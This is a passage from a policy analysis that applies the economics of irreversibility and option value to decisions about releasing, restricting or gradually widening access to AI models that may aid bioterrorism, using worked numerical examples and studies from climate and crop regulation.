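That conclusion depends heavily on the $1 trillion figure, which is close to the loss from the smallest outbreak that would count under the forecasters' definition. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase he valued at about $100 billion a year. This implies a loss of nearly $12 trillion per epidemic. With that loss, the two worse results in the table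 would add about $47 billion and $118 billion a year in expected losses, and a trial could easily justify a restriction costing $12 billion.

Righetti's range for the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%, so his estimate can't settle whether a trial is worth waiting for. But it shows that the answer can depend on the likely size of an outbreak. An analyst who has spent months on uplift might do better to spend some time estimating that size.

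The assumption that a restriction removes all the added risk is also generous, though perhaps not by much. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, so these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. A restriction that was equally effective would save $3.6 billion instead of $4 billion after the middle result, which is still more than the $3 billion it costs.

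### Waiting for an imperfect test

In a more realistic version of the release example, the company's test is imperfect. As before, publishing now is worth 6. After a year's wait, publishing a safe model brings 12 and publishing a dangerous one loses 88. The chance that the model is dangerous is 10%. The test catches 70% of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If the company waits, it publishes only if the test raises no alarm.

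The company then publishes a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Waiting is worth 0.81 × 12 − 0.03 × 88 = 7.1, which is more than the 6 from publishing at once. If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 20% of safe ones, waiting is worth 0.72 × 12 − 0.05 × 88 = 4.2, and the company should publish at once.

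| Test available after a year | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.8 | 8.8 | Wait |
| Catches 70%, 10% false alarms | 7.1 | 5.1 | Wait |
| Catches 50%, 20% false alarms | 4.2 | 2.2 | Release now |
| None | 2 | 0 | Release now |

The weaker test still has a quasi-option value of 2.2, but that isn't enough to justify waiting.

The better test raises an alarm 16% of the time, and more than half of those alarms (9 of the 16 percentage points) are false. The company should still hold the model back after an alarm, because the model then has about a 44% chance of being dangerous, far above the 12% at which publishing stops being worthwhile. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls to 3.6%.

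The Active Site trial gives more realistic figures. Suppose a dangerous model doubles a novice's odds of success and a harmless one has no effect. A trial with the same power would catch 36% of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 5% of harmless ones. Waiting for it would be worth 4.6, less than releasing now. If only models that triple the odds are dangerous, the trial would catch 73% of them, and waiting would be worth 7.9. With 300 people in each group, the trial would catch about 80% of the models that double the odds, and waiting would be worth 8.5. Enlarging the trial could therefore change the best decision from releasing now to waiting.

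A test can also be too weak to change the decision of a company that is already worried. If the chance of danger is 20%, the company would not publish without more information. A clear result on the weaker test would lower that chance only to 13.5%, which is above the 12% threshold. The company would keep the weights private whatever the result, so the quasi-option value of waiting for this test is zero. The better test would still be useful, since a clear result would lower the chance to about 8%.

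Delay also makes a test less valuable. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of danger, if the second year would bring 4 of the 12 in later benefits, waiting two years for results would leave only 8. A perfect test would make waiting worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, still more than 6. But the test that catches 70% would make it worth only 3.7, so the extra year's delay would reverse the decision.

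## Weighing irreversible harm against irreversible precaution

The company in the release example could end its hold as soon as it knew that the model was safe. If a government imposes the hold, nobody may be able or willing to lift it, so either releasing the model or holding it back could be permanent. Economists have studied this problem in climate policy since the 1990s, and they later studied it for genetically modified crops. They have a rule for how far a policy's benefits should exceed its costs before a government commits to it. When nobody can estimate the harm, they can instead work out how large it would have to be to justify holding back.

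### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two opposing irreversibilities that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The sunk costs of a policy, such as a power company's spending on filters, are a reason to delay it. But pollution that builds up in the meantime may last for decades, and preventing damage that nobody could reverse later is a reason to act early. Pindyck calls this prevention a sunk benefit.

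To compare them, he models a government that can pay a one-off cost K at any time to permanently end a pollutant's emissions. Let B be the present value of the damage this would prevent. The government knows how much damage a ton of the pollutant does today, but that figure changes randomly over time, and B changes with it. Under the ordinary rule, the government acts as soon as B exceeds K.

By acting, however, the government gives up the option to decide later. Pindyck shows that this option is worth AB^γ, where A is a constant and γ is a number above 1. If the damage has no upward or downward trend,

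γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in damage. (With a trend of α a year, γ is ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²).)

Two conditions hold at the best moment to act. The option is worth exactly as much as acting, so AB^γ = B − K. A small rise in B also adds the same amount to both sides, so γAB^(γ−1) = 1. Multiplying the second equation by B and substituting the first gives γ(B − K) = B, and therefore

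B = K × γ/(γ − 1).

So the government should wait until the damage it would prevent is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost. With no trend, a discount rate r of 4% and a volatility σ of 20%, 2r/σ² is 2, so γ = ½ + √2.25 = 2 and the multiplier is also 2.

In Pindyck's example, the policy costs $2 billion and each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year. Ending the emissions would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so under the ordinary rule the government would act now, for a gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, which is more than that gain. Accounting for this option raises the threshold for acting from $16 of damage a ton to $32. At a volatility of 40%, the corrected threshold would be 3.7 times the ordinary one, rather than twice.

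The sunk benefit enters the calculation through B. In the example, 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If none did, each ton would do more damage over time, and the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21. The multiplier would still be 2, though, and in this model more uncertainty always means more delay. According to Pindyck, this is because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while another month of inaction adds only a month of pollution.

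Publishing model weights makes the model permanently available, while withholding them for another month forgoes a month of benefits. The higher threshold should therefore apply to whichever step is the larger commitment, which could be a permanent law restricting a hosted model or the release of an open-weight one.

The multiplier also assumes that damage changes gradually, so that a government that waits can watch the danger grow and act in time. An outbreak might give no such warning.

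### When repeal recovers the cost

In that model, repealing the policy recovers none of its cost. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, drops this assumption in a simpler version. The government either acts now or decides in ten years, when it will learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton. Both are equally likely. If the policy is permanent, waiting is better by $87 million. If the government can repeal the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost, acting now is better by $98 million. By the same calculation, acting now and waiting are equally good when repeal recovers about 75% of the cost.

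The multiplier shrinks because the government can limit its losses by repealing the policy if the danger turns out to be small. If every cost stopped on repeal, adopting the policy would leave every option open. If the damage also had no trend, the multiplier would be 1 and the ordinary rule would be correct.

Most of the burden of a filter on biology questions ends when the company loosens it, so the case for delaying a filter is weaker than the case for delaying a rule that makes laboratories rebuild. Pindyck also counts the political difficulty of changing a policy already in place, so a law can be hard to reverse even if every expense it causes would stop on the day of repeal.

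In Pindyck's model, waiting to adopt a permanent policy can become more valuable even when the worst case gets worse. If the damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. The government would have the policy in place in the bad case either way, so the change depends on how much it would regret the policy in the good case. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) finds the opposite when the damage is irreversible, because the possibility of bad news then drives the decision. Someone who wants to delay a law should therefore explain what the law would cost if AI proved harmless, and someone who wants to delay a release should explain what harm the release would do if the model proved dangerous.

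### Why the models disagree

In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) studied the same conflict in climate policy. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, in case the harm is permanent, or to spend less now on pollution controls, in case they prove a waste. According to Pindyck's 2006 review, the net effect in Kolstad's model depends on how quickly greenhouse gases dissipate, how quickly the control equipment wears out, and the expected benefit of the controls.

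The review also describes a second study by Kolstad, which simulated 20 ten-year periods. Only the sunk cost of the equipment mattered in that study, because warming is so slow that a government that has emitted too much can emit slightly less later. Kolstad's paper *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may encourage flexibility.

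These results don't carry over easily to model weights. Pindyck explains that irreversibility affects today's decision if people might later want to do something it prevents. In climate policy, that could mean wanting negative emissions, which he found hard to imagine in practice. The equivalent for an AI developer is wanting to unpublish a model. In the release example, there is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the company would want to unpublish it. Kolstad's simulation is a better guide to hosted models, since a company that has allowed too much can allow less later.

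The possibility of a catastrophe can also reverse the result. According to the review, studies that include a possible catastrophe support earlier and stricter controls, but only if the controls would make it much less likely. If a comparable model from another developer would soon give attackers the same help, restricting one model would achieve little, however bad an outbreak would be. Pindyck adds that these studies mostly assume the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence.

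Even without a catastrophe, whether more uncertainty favours acting now or waiting depends on the model. Saphores and Carr also examine investment in cutting a long-lasting pollutant, but they find that large enough uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions immediately. In their review *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning*, LaRiviere, Kling and colleagues (2018) conclude that irreversible outcomes tend to favour precaution, while irreversible decisions tend to be delayed.

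For a danger with a point of no return, it matters most whether action becomes worthwhile before that point. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) uses the example of Asian carp, which have spread north through the Mississippi River and are usually thought to be impossible to remove once established in the Great Lakes. The invasion becomes irreversible at one threshold, and the damage justifies the sunk costs of stopping it at another. Society can act in time if it reaches the economic threshold first, but otherwise the invasion is already irreversible by the time the policy looks worthwhile.

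In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims and Finnoff (2016) note that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. They suggest that people who disagree about a policy may hold different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is.

A government that waits for proof of uplift before restricting open-weight models may get it too late to stop the release of a dangerous one. The Active Site trial took more than a year, while open-weight models trail closed ones by perhaps four to ten months. If the lag is the same in biology, a trial that slow would show that a closed model was dangerous only after people could download a similar one. To act in time, the government would need faster trials or have to act on weaker evidence.

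### Working backwards from the benefits

Researchers have applied this theory to a biological technology. In 1998 the European Union in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, asked whether that was the right decision for a sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. They call an effect reversible if it ends when farmers stop planting the crop. Higher profits are an example. Genes that spread to wild plants would be an irreversible cost. The crop could also bring irreversible benefits, because farmers who spray fewer harmful chemicals do less lasting damage to their health and to wildlife.

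Let W be the reversible benefits, R the irreversible benefits and I the irreversible costs. The Union should allow the crop if W is at least h × (I − R). The hurdle rate h is the same kind of multiplier as Pindyck's γ/(γ − 1), but here it counts against releasing the technology instead of against regulating it. Since nobody could estimate I reliably, Demont and colleagues calculated the largest value that the benefits would justify:

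I* = R + W/h.

"Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet: the one euro question" found that the European Union was right to hold back transgenic sugar beet if the average household valued the possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more. Holding it back cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits.

Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, repeated the exercise for two kinds of modified maize. With farm subsidies included, France was losing about €62 million a year by not growing pest-resistant maize and about €29 million a year by not growing herbicide-tolerant maize. The hurdle rate for the Netherlands was about 5.5, so reversible benefits of €55 million would justify irreversible costs of only €10 million, plus the value of any irreversible benefits.

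Wesseler and colleagues saw a difficulty for politicians in these figures, because the tolerable cost was very small per citizen but much larger per farm. A slight worry shared by everyone could therefore justify a ban that cost each farmer a great deal. *Genetically Modified Herbicide Resistant Rapeseed in Germany* (Wree and Sauer, 2016) reached a similar result, finding a German ban appropriate only if Germans value all the irreversible costs, from the crop's introduction onwards, at €13.80 or more per person.

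An analyst can't tell from this method whether people do value the costs that highly. Demont and colleagues also treat farm profits as the main uncertainty and assume, for the calculation, that the irreversible costs are known. With AI-enabled biological risk, the main uncertainty is the size of the harm, so an analyst should not borrow their hurdle rates.

We can still ask their question about the release example. Publishing now brings benefits of 16, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Under the ordinary rule, the company should publish if a dangerous model would do less than 160 of harm. If the company can wait and learn, publishing now is best only if that harm is below 52, which means the benefits must be about three times the expected harm. An analyst who can estimate what a model is worth to vaccine researchers, but has little idea how much harm an outbreak would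 do, can calculate this threshold for the model and ask whether the harm from a plausible outbreak would exceed it.

The crop studies also show that a delay may not produce the information people wanted. *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve* compares the case for pest-resistant maize in 1995 and 2004. The need for more information had been a major argument for delaying new crops, yet the study still describes evidence on the irreversible costs as scarce.

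Delays also did not always end easily. Demont and colleagues assumed that the European Union could lift its moratorium at almost any time, but Wree and Sauer found that Germany still banned genetically modified rapeseed in 2016. The ban may have reflected what Germans wanted, but an analyst still should not assume that a government will end a restriction just because it can.

### Whether passing a law is the irreversible step

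Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in February 2025, argues that legislators can wait and keep the option to regulate later because other tools exist. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection law and the power to order product recalls. He thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

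He also concedes that keeping this option open leaves companies uncertain about future rules, which is one reason some of them ask for legislation. But he thinks a badly designed law passed in haste could be worse.

In a 2024 article, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) presented AI and biology as a case where waiting had proved worthwhile. According to ITIF, experts warned in 2023 that chatbots could make bioterrorism easy, and some wanted to ban open models. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that then-current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift. ITIF concluded that a ban on open models would have been a severe overreaction, and preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker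 uses.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in April 2024, but the findings concerned the models available then. The Active Site trial's result for mid-2025 models partly supports ITIF's view, but the 2026 reanalysis, in which RAND itself took part, and Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 are evidence against it.

The evidence from 2024 was a good reason not to ban the models available then, but it is a poor reason to leave 2026 models unregulated. A ban passed in 2023 would have done limited damage if legislators had lifted it when the reassuring results arrived, but keeping it would have denied the public the benefits of every open model since.

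Some American rules ended within weeks and others have lasted for decades, so the record doesn't clearly show whether they would have kept it. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, lists political inflexibility alongside sunk costs as a reason policies are hard to reverse. Rinehart's argument is therefore stronger against a statute with no end date than against a measure that an official can withdraw.

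The value of waiting also depends on what happens while legislators wait. Suppose that in the release example they postpone a law and the company publishes its weights. Society gets the 6 from immediate release, and no later law or recall order can recover the copies. Detecting misuse would help only if someone could then stop it. The legislators could still regulate the next model, but they could no longer prevent the release of this one.

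Rinehart may well be right about hosted models. If withdrawing a dangerous model would still leave harm of 20, opening access now is worth 14.8 − 2 = 12.8, compared with 10.8 for waiting. Legislators can leave a hosted model alone for a year and still have it withdrawn if it proves dangerous.

### A hold that might never end

Suppose a government orders the company to keep its weights private for a year while it learns whether the model is dangerous. Let q be the chance that the order stays in force even though the model proves safe. The whole 10.8 from waiting comes from publishing a safe model later, so the order is worth 10.8 × (1 − q). Releasing now is worth 6. The two are equal when

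q = 1 − 6/10.8 = 0.44.

If there is more than a 44% chance that the order will never be lifted, the company should release the model now. If the order always ends on time but the delay destroys some of the later benefits, for example because a research team breaks up, waiting is worthwhile only if less than 44% of those benefits are lost.

Smaller problems can combine to make immediate release the better choice. With a 25% chance of a permanent order and a 25% loss of later benefits, waiting is worth 10.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 6.1, barely more than releasing now. If both figures are 30%, waiting is worth 5.3, less than releasing now.

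The break-even chance depends heavily on how likely the model is to be dangerous:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait, if the order ends on time | Break-even chance of a permanent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 11.4 | 4% |
| 8% | 8 | 11.0 | 28% |
| 10% | 6 | 10.8 | 44% |
| 12% | 4 | 10.6 | 62% |
| 14% | 2 | 10.3 | 81% |
| 16% | 0 | 10.1 | 100% |

Someone who puts the danger at 5% has good reason to oppose the order if there is even a small chance that it will become permanent, while someone who puts it above 16% should prefer a permanent ban to immediate release. Two people who agree about how governments behave can therefore still disagree about the order because they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

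When the test is imperfect, a much smaller risk of the hold lasting too long is enough to make waiting not worthwhile. Waiting for the test that catches 70% of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 10% of safe ones was worth 7.1, but a 15% chance that the hold would outlast a clear result makes immediate release better. A government that wants to justify a hold therefore needs both a good test and a credible way to end it.

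A hold can also overrun without becoming permanent. Suppose the later benefits of 12 would arrive evenly over three years. The hold could then overrun by about 16 months with a perfect test, but only about four months with the imperfect test, before immediate release would have been better. The American pause on gain-of-function funding overran by about 19 months.

These figures count against a government order more than against a company's own decision to wait. A company that voluntarily withholds its weights can publish them once it is satisfied with the results, so the chance that a law will become permanent gives it no reason to publish today. However, the loss of later benefits counts against waiting no matter who makes the decision.

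## Checking whether the case for waiting holds

The release example assumes that the company can only publish or not publish, that it learns the truth before any harm occurs, and that nobody else releases a similar model while it waits. Where a real decision differs, the prospect of learning may be worth less, or may even be a reason to take more risk now.

### Is the choice all-or-nothing?

If a company must either publish a model's weights or keep them private, the prospect of learning more later can never favour publishing. In the two-period model, learning adds nothing to the value of publishing and can only add to the value of holding back. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for any payoffs, and also showed that the result can fail when the decision-maker chooses an amount instead of one of two options.

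In Epstein's model, a decision-maker chooses an amount x₁ now, receives a message about the unknown, and then chooses x₂. Let J(x₁, ξ) be the best average payoff she can get from x₁ if she later holds the beliefs ξ, a list of probabilities. The slope of J with respect to x₁ is the value to her of a little more x₁, and Epstein's condition concerns how this slope varies with her beliefs. A more informative message spreads her possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the slope is convex in beliefs (curves upwards), the wider spread raises its average, and she should choose at least as much x₁ as she would with a less informative message. If the slope is concave, she should choose no more than she would with the less informative message. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular risk and message.

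In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for roads. Paving is permanent, but it affects later welfare only by limiting how much farmland can remain. The prospect of better information is therefore a reason to pave less. In another example, someone divides her wealth between spending and saving before she knows what her savings will earn. She can't save money she has already spent, so spending is irreversible too. Yet the prospect of learning can lead her to spend more now, because she will invest better later and has less reason to worry about the future.

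Access to a hosted model can work like the second example. Suppose a company chooses what share of users to allow biological help, a₁ in the first year and a₂ in the second. The benefit in a year is a − a²/2, so each extra user adds less than the one before. The harm is (θ/2)(a₁ + a₂)², so it grows faster than total access, and nobody can undo it. The unknown θ is either 0 or 2, with equal probability.

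If the company will learn nothing, it should open the model to a third of users in each year. If it will learn θ after the first year, it should start with half of them, then admit everyone if θ is 0 and nobody if θ is 2. It can start with more users because it will stop in time if the model is dangerous. A company that learns nothing will keep giving access to a dangerous model in the second year, which makes each extra user in the first year more harmful.

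Irreversibility still makes the company more cautious here. Suppose θ is 4 with probability ¼ and otherwise 0, so its average is still 1. If the company could choose a negative a₂, undoing some of the first year's exposure at a cost, it would start with two thirds of users. Because it can't, it should start with half, which is still more than the third it would choose if it expected to learn nothing.

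Climate policy has a similar structure, since today's emissions add directly to later damage. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't be used to determine whether learning favours higher or lower emissions today. They derived a separate condition under which learning favours lower emissions. But when they added learning to an existing empirical model, the prospect of better information was, for most parameter values, a reason to cut emissions less today. Many economists had inferred from Arrow and Fisher's work that it was a reason to cut them more.

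In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) traced the direction of the effect to people's attitudes to risk. In their model, society consumes an amount c₁ of a good in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the good may be toxic. A fraction δ of c₁ remains toxic in the second period, and each toxic unit does damage x, which nobody yet knows. Welfare in the second period is v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)), where v converts consumption minus damage into welfare.

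Two properties of v matter:

- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble over her consumption.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly she wants to save more when her future becomes riskier.

For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better information reduces first-period consumption if P is at least 2A. If P is below 2A, it increases consumption unless irreversibility prevents this. Learning makes society better off later on average, which weakens the reason to hold back now, especially when A is high. It also makes later consumption depend on the news, which is a reason to prepare for bad news, especially when P is high.

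The condition becomes simple if people have constant relative risk aversion γ, meaning that a 1% fall in consumption always makes an extra dollar worth about γ% more. Then v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c if γ = 1, which gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. P is at least 2A only if γ is no higher than 1. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and explaining the high historical return on shares would require a γ of about 30. The condition may therefore fail for many plausible attitudes to risk.

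Their simulations show how much γ can matter. In one, the damage is either high or low with equal probability, and a message will move the probability of high damage to 70% or 30%. When γ is ½, expecting this message cuts initial consumption from 10 to 4. If society also can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. When γ is 2, expecting a more informative message raises initial consumption if the stock is removable. If it isn't, consumption can rise or fall, depending on how informative the message is. When γ is 1, learning affects initial consumption only if the stock is irreversible. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning made little difference in several climate models with logarithmic welfare.

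Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary. They think the irreversibility effect holds widely, and that the exceptions are "somewhat special and probably not empirically important". The two results are compatible because, without the condition, learning can still favour caution in particular cases, as it sometimes does in the simulation with γ at 2, though not for every possible risk and message. An analyst who finds that the condition fails therefore has to work out from the payoffs whether learning favours caution. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, remained sceptical, writing that the option-value argument for precaution has "a weak economic basis" because other effects are also present.

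None of this is a problem for the decision to publish weights, because that choice is all-or-nothing. It also isn't a problem for a hosted model if benefits and harm are both proportional to access. But if today's exposure adds to later harm and each extra user does more damage than the last, the company can't assume that expecting to learn is a reason to start small.

If a step can be undone at some cost, it is also harder to predict whether the prospect of learning favours doing more or less now. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considered land that its owner can restore at a fixed cost per unit, and found no general rule. He concluded that the prospect of learning favours more development if the initial amount is small and less if it is large.

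### Does the information arrive before the harm?

A pandemic's permanence can make waiting seem valuable even when nobody expects to learn anything in time. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, studied the extreme case of a catastrophe that arrives at random and permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. Pindyck says this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect because it "simply increases the effective discount rate".

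Suppose society receives benefits of b a year until a catastrophe, which arrives at a rate of p a year. The chance that it has not happened after t years is e^(−pt). With a discount rate of r, the benefits in year t are worth b × e^(−rt) × e^(−pt) today, and adding them up over all future years gives b/(r + p). If r is 4% and p is 1%, the total is 20b instead of 25b, as if the discount rate were 5%. Narain and Fisher conclude that delaying an irreversible decision has no option value in this case, because nobody can use what the catastrophe reveals about whether the danger was real.

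A higher discount rate makes little difference to the case for a one-year wait. In the release example, waiting was better as long as a dollar in the later years was worth more than about 45 cents today. A 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that the company can't influence would reduce a dollar to 99 cents.

But Pindyck's summary is too brief for a risk that the decision-maker can influence. In Narain and Fisher's fuller model, the arrival rate p(M) rises with the stock of pollution M. An extra unit of pollution adds p′(M) × V to the expected loss each year, where V is the value of everything society would lose. This is a reason for precaution even if nobody learns anything. Narain and Fisher also simulated a milder catastrophe that people survive, and that shows them how bad the damage will be. When emissions raised the risk of this catastrophe, the permanence of the gases was a reason to emit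 less today, and the sunk cost of pollution controls no longer affected the decision.

A pandemic's permanence raises the estimate of the harm but doesn't by itself make waiting valuable. If the harm is large enough, the company should keep the weights private for good. If no test will ever identify a dangerous model, the company will never learn what it needs to act on a promise to "reconsider when we know more."

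Information can also arrive before the disaster and still be too late. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, described lakes that may never recover if pollution continues beyond a critical period. The fish may not disappear until later, but a finding that arrives after the critical period has no value for saving the lake, because stopping the pollution then won't reverse the damage.

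An analyst should therefore ask when the harm becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone can see it. With published weights, that could be the day an attacker downloads them, even if the attack takes years to prepare. With a hosted model, it could be the day the attacker gets the last piece of help he needs. If a company opens access and watches for outbreaks, its evidence would come too late to prevent the harm, while signs of attempted misuse could come in time.

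We can put a figure on this for the hosted version of the release example. Opening access now was worth 14.8 − 0.1R, where R was the harm that withdrawal would not prevent. Suppose withdrawal prevents all the harm if it comes before the attacker has what he needs, and none otherwise. R is then 100 times the chance that withdrawal comes too late, and waiting is better if that chance is above 40%. A company that could detect misuse within days might reasonably open access now, but one that expected to learn of misuse from a public-health agency should wait for its test.

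### Does the decision-maker control the option?

A company that holds back its model keeps the choice open only as long as nobody else makes it. Suppose that at the end of the year, just before the company gets its answer, another developer publishes an equivalent model. The public gets the later benefits of 12 and bears the 10% chance of losing 100, so waiting turns out to be worth 2 instead of 10.8. If this happens with probability s, waiting is worth

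10.8 × (1 − s) + 2s = 10.8 − 8.8s.

This equals the 6 from releasing now when s is 4.8/8.8, or about 55%. Above that, the company should release immediately, because the danger will probably arrive anyway and waiting only delays the benefits.

The break-even probability of a rival release rises with the chance that the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 5%, waiting becomes the worse choice at a 9% chance of a rival release, compared with 77% if the chance of danger is 20%. A weaker test lowers the break-even probability, which falls from 55% to 21% with the test that catches 70% of dangerous models.

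An early rival release does less to weaken the case for waiting than a late one does. If the rival publishes halfway through the year, the public also gets half of the first year's benefits, so waiting is worth 4 in that case and the break-even probability rises to 71%. If the rival publishes on the first day, the public gets 6, the same as it would have got from the company.

That calculation covers gains and losses to society as a whole. If the company loses customers to the rival and the rival serves them equally well, an analyst should not count this as a loss to the public.

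This check depends on how likely a rival release is. If the lag of four to ten months between closed and open-weight models also holds in biology, a developer at the frontier should expect an equivalent open-weight model within a year. A one-year hold by one company could then easily fail the check. A developer is more likely to pass if its rivals remove hazardous material from their training data. A hold that binds every leading developer would also lower s.

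Competition can also lead developers to release earlier. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose products improve at a slowing rate. The first to release gets more than half of the market, so each firm has a reason to release just before the other. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), the discount rate is 10%, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years, at 91% of the highest possible quality, while a firm with a rival would release after about nine months, at 51%.

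Qi also argues that a compulsory delay between announcing an AI model and releasing it would backfire, but the payoffs in Qi's analysis don't seem to support this. Qi assumes that firms have to stop improving a model once they announce it, and concludes that a delay would make them announce sooner and release a worse one. In the example, a six-month delay would reduce quality to about 20%. But a delay of Δ years multiplies the payoffs of the first and second firm by the same factor, e^(−0.1Δ), so it gives neither a reason to announce sooner. With a six-month delay, they should release models of the same quality six months later.

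Two other assumptions limit how well the model applies to biology. It assumes that better AI systems do less harm, which may be true of careless mistakes, but a more capable system could give an attacker more help. It also assumes that firms never learn anything about the danger, so waiting has no option value. Two results still apply to biology. A firm may release earlier than it would if it were the only one, and a minimum standard for every firm can remove the reason to rush.

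Developers have used this reasoning. In February 2026, according to Qi, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models when its safety measures lagged behind the models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. He was not talking specifically about publishing weights, but the claim would be too strong in the release example, where waiting alone is still worth 8.2 with a 30% chance of a rival release, compared with 6 for publishing now.

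Even when a rival release is certain, a delay may help defenders prepare. During the year, vaccine researchers and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA could use the hosted model while attackers still had no copy to alter. Suppose this would reduce the harm from a dangerous model from 100 to H. If a rival is sure to publish at the end of the year, waiting is worth 12 − 0.1H. This is at least as good as publishing now, which is worth 6, if defenders can prevent at least 40% of the harm (H is no more than 60). If they could prevent only 20%, waiting would still be better as long as the chance of a rival release was below 71%.

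A shorter delay is easier to justify. Waiting three months would give up about 1, a quarter of the first year's benefits, so defenders would have to prevent only a tenth of the harm. That may still be too much to expect. A screening company might update its software in three months, but nobody could develop a new vaccine and distribute it worldwide in that time. The developer would also have to warn defenders and give them early access to the model so they could use the time to prepare.

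## Choosing how fast to widen access

A developer that hosts its model can widen access gradually. It might admit a few laboratories and then a few thousand, or allow questions about enzymes a year before questions about viruses. Economists have built several models of how fast to spread a technology that may prove harmful. Their recommendations range from waiting decades to opening access at once, largely because some economists assume that information about the harm arrives with time and others assume that it comes from use.

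### When time brings the information

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of causing a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ a year, and from then on the new technology does damage every year in each sector that uses it. Those sectors would do better to go back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

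Each year without a disaster lowers μ. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that μ falls equally fast whether every sector uses the new technology or none does, so all learning in their model comes from waiting.

Let O be a sector's yearly output with the old technology, N its output with the new one, and D the yearly damage after a disaster. O grows at a rate of g₀, N and D both grow at g₁, and the discount rate is r. The sector should adopt the new technology if

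N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g₀) + (D − N)/(r − g₁)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of a disaster and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back afterward. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, since the sector loses the old technology's output for good and bears damage that exceeds what the new technology produces.

Suppose the two technologies start with equal quality, but the new one suits this sector better and raises its output by 10%, from 1 to 1.1. A disaster would do damage of 2 a year. The discount rate is 5%, and the old technology grows at 1% and the new one at 3%. Adopting now gains 0.1, while being stuck with the new technology in a disaster means a loss of 1/0.04 + 0.9/0.02 = 25 + 45 = 70. Adoption is therefore justified only if μλη is below 0.1/70, or 0.14%. If the sector could never reverse its adoption, η would be 1, and the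 yearly chance of disaster would have to be below 0.14%. If η were 5%, the limit would be 2.9%.

Sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer, which is why the best path is gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman's own example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years for it (so λ is 5%) and a 50% chance of being stuck. With those values, and the other figures from the case above, sectors should wait this long before adopting:

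| Yearly damage after a disaster | New technology grows at 3% | New technology grows at 4% |
|---|---|---|
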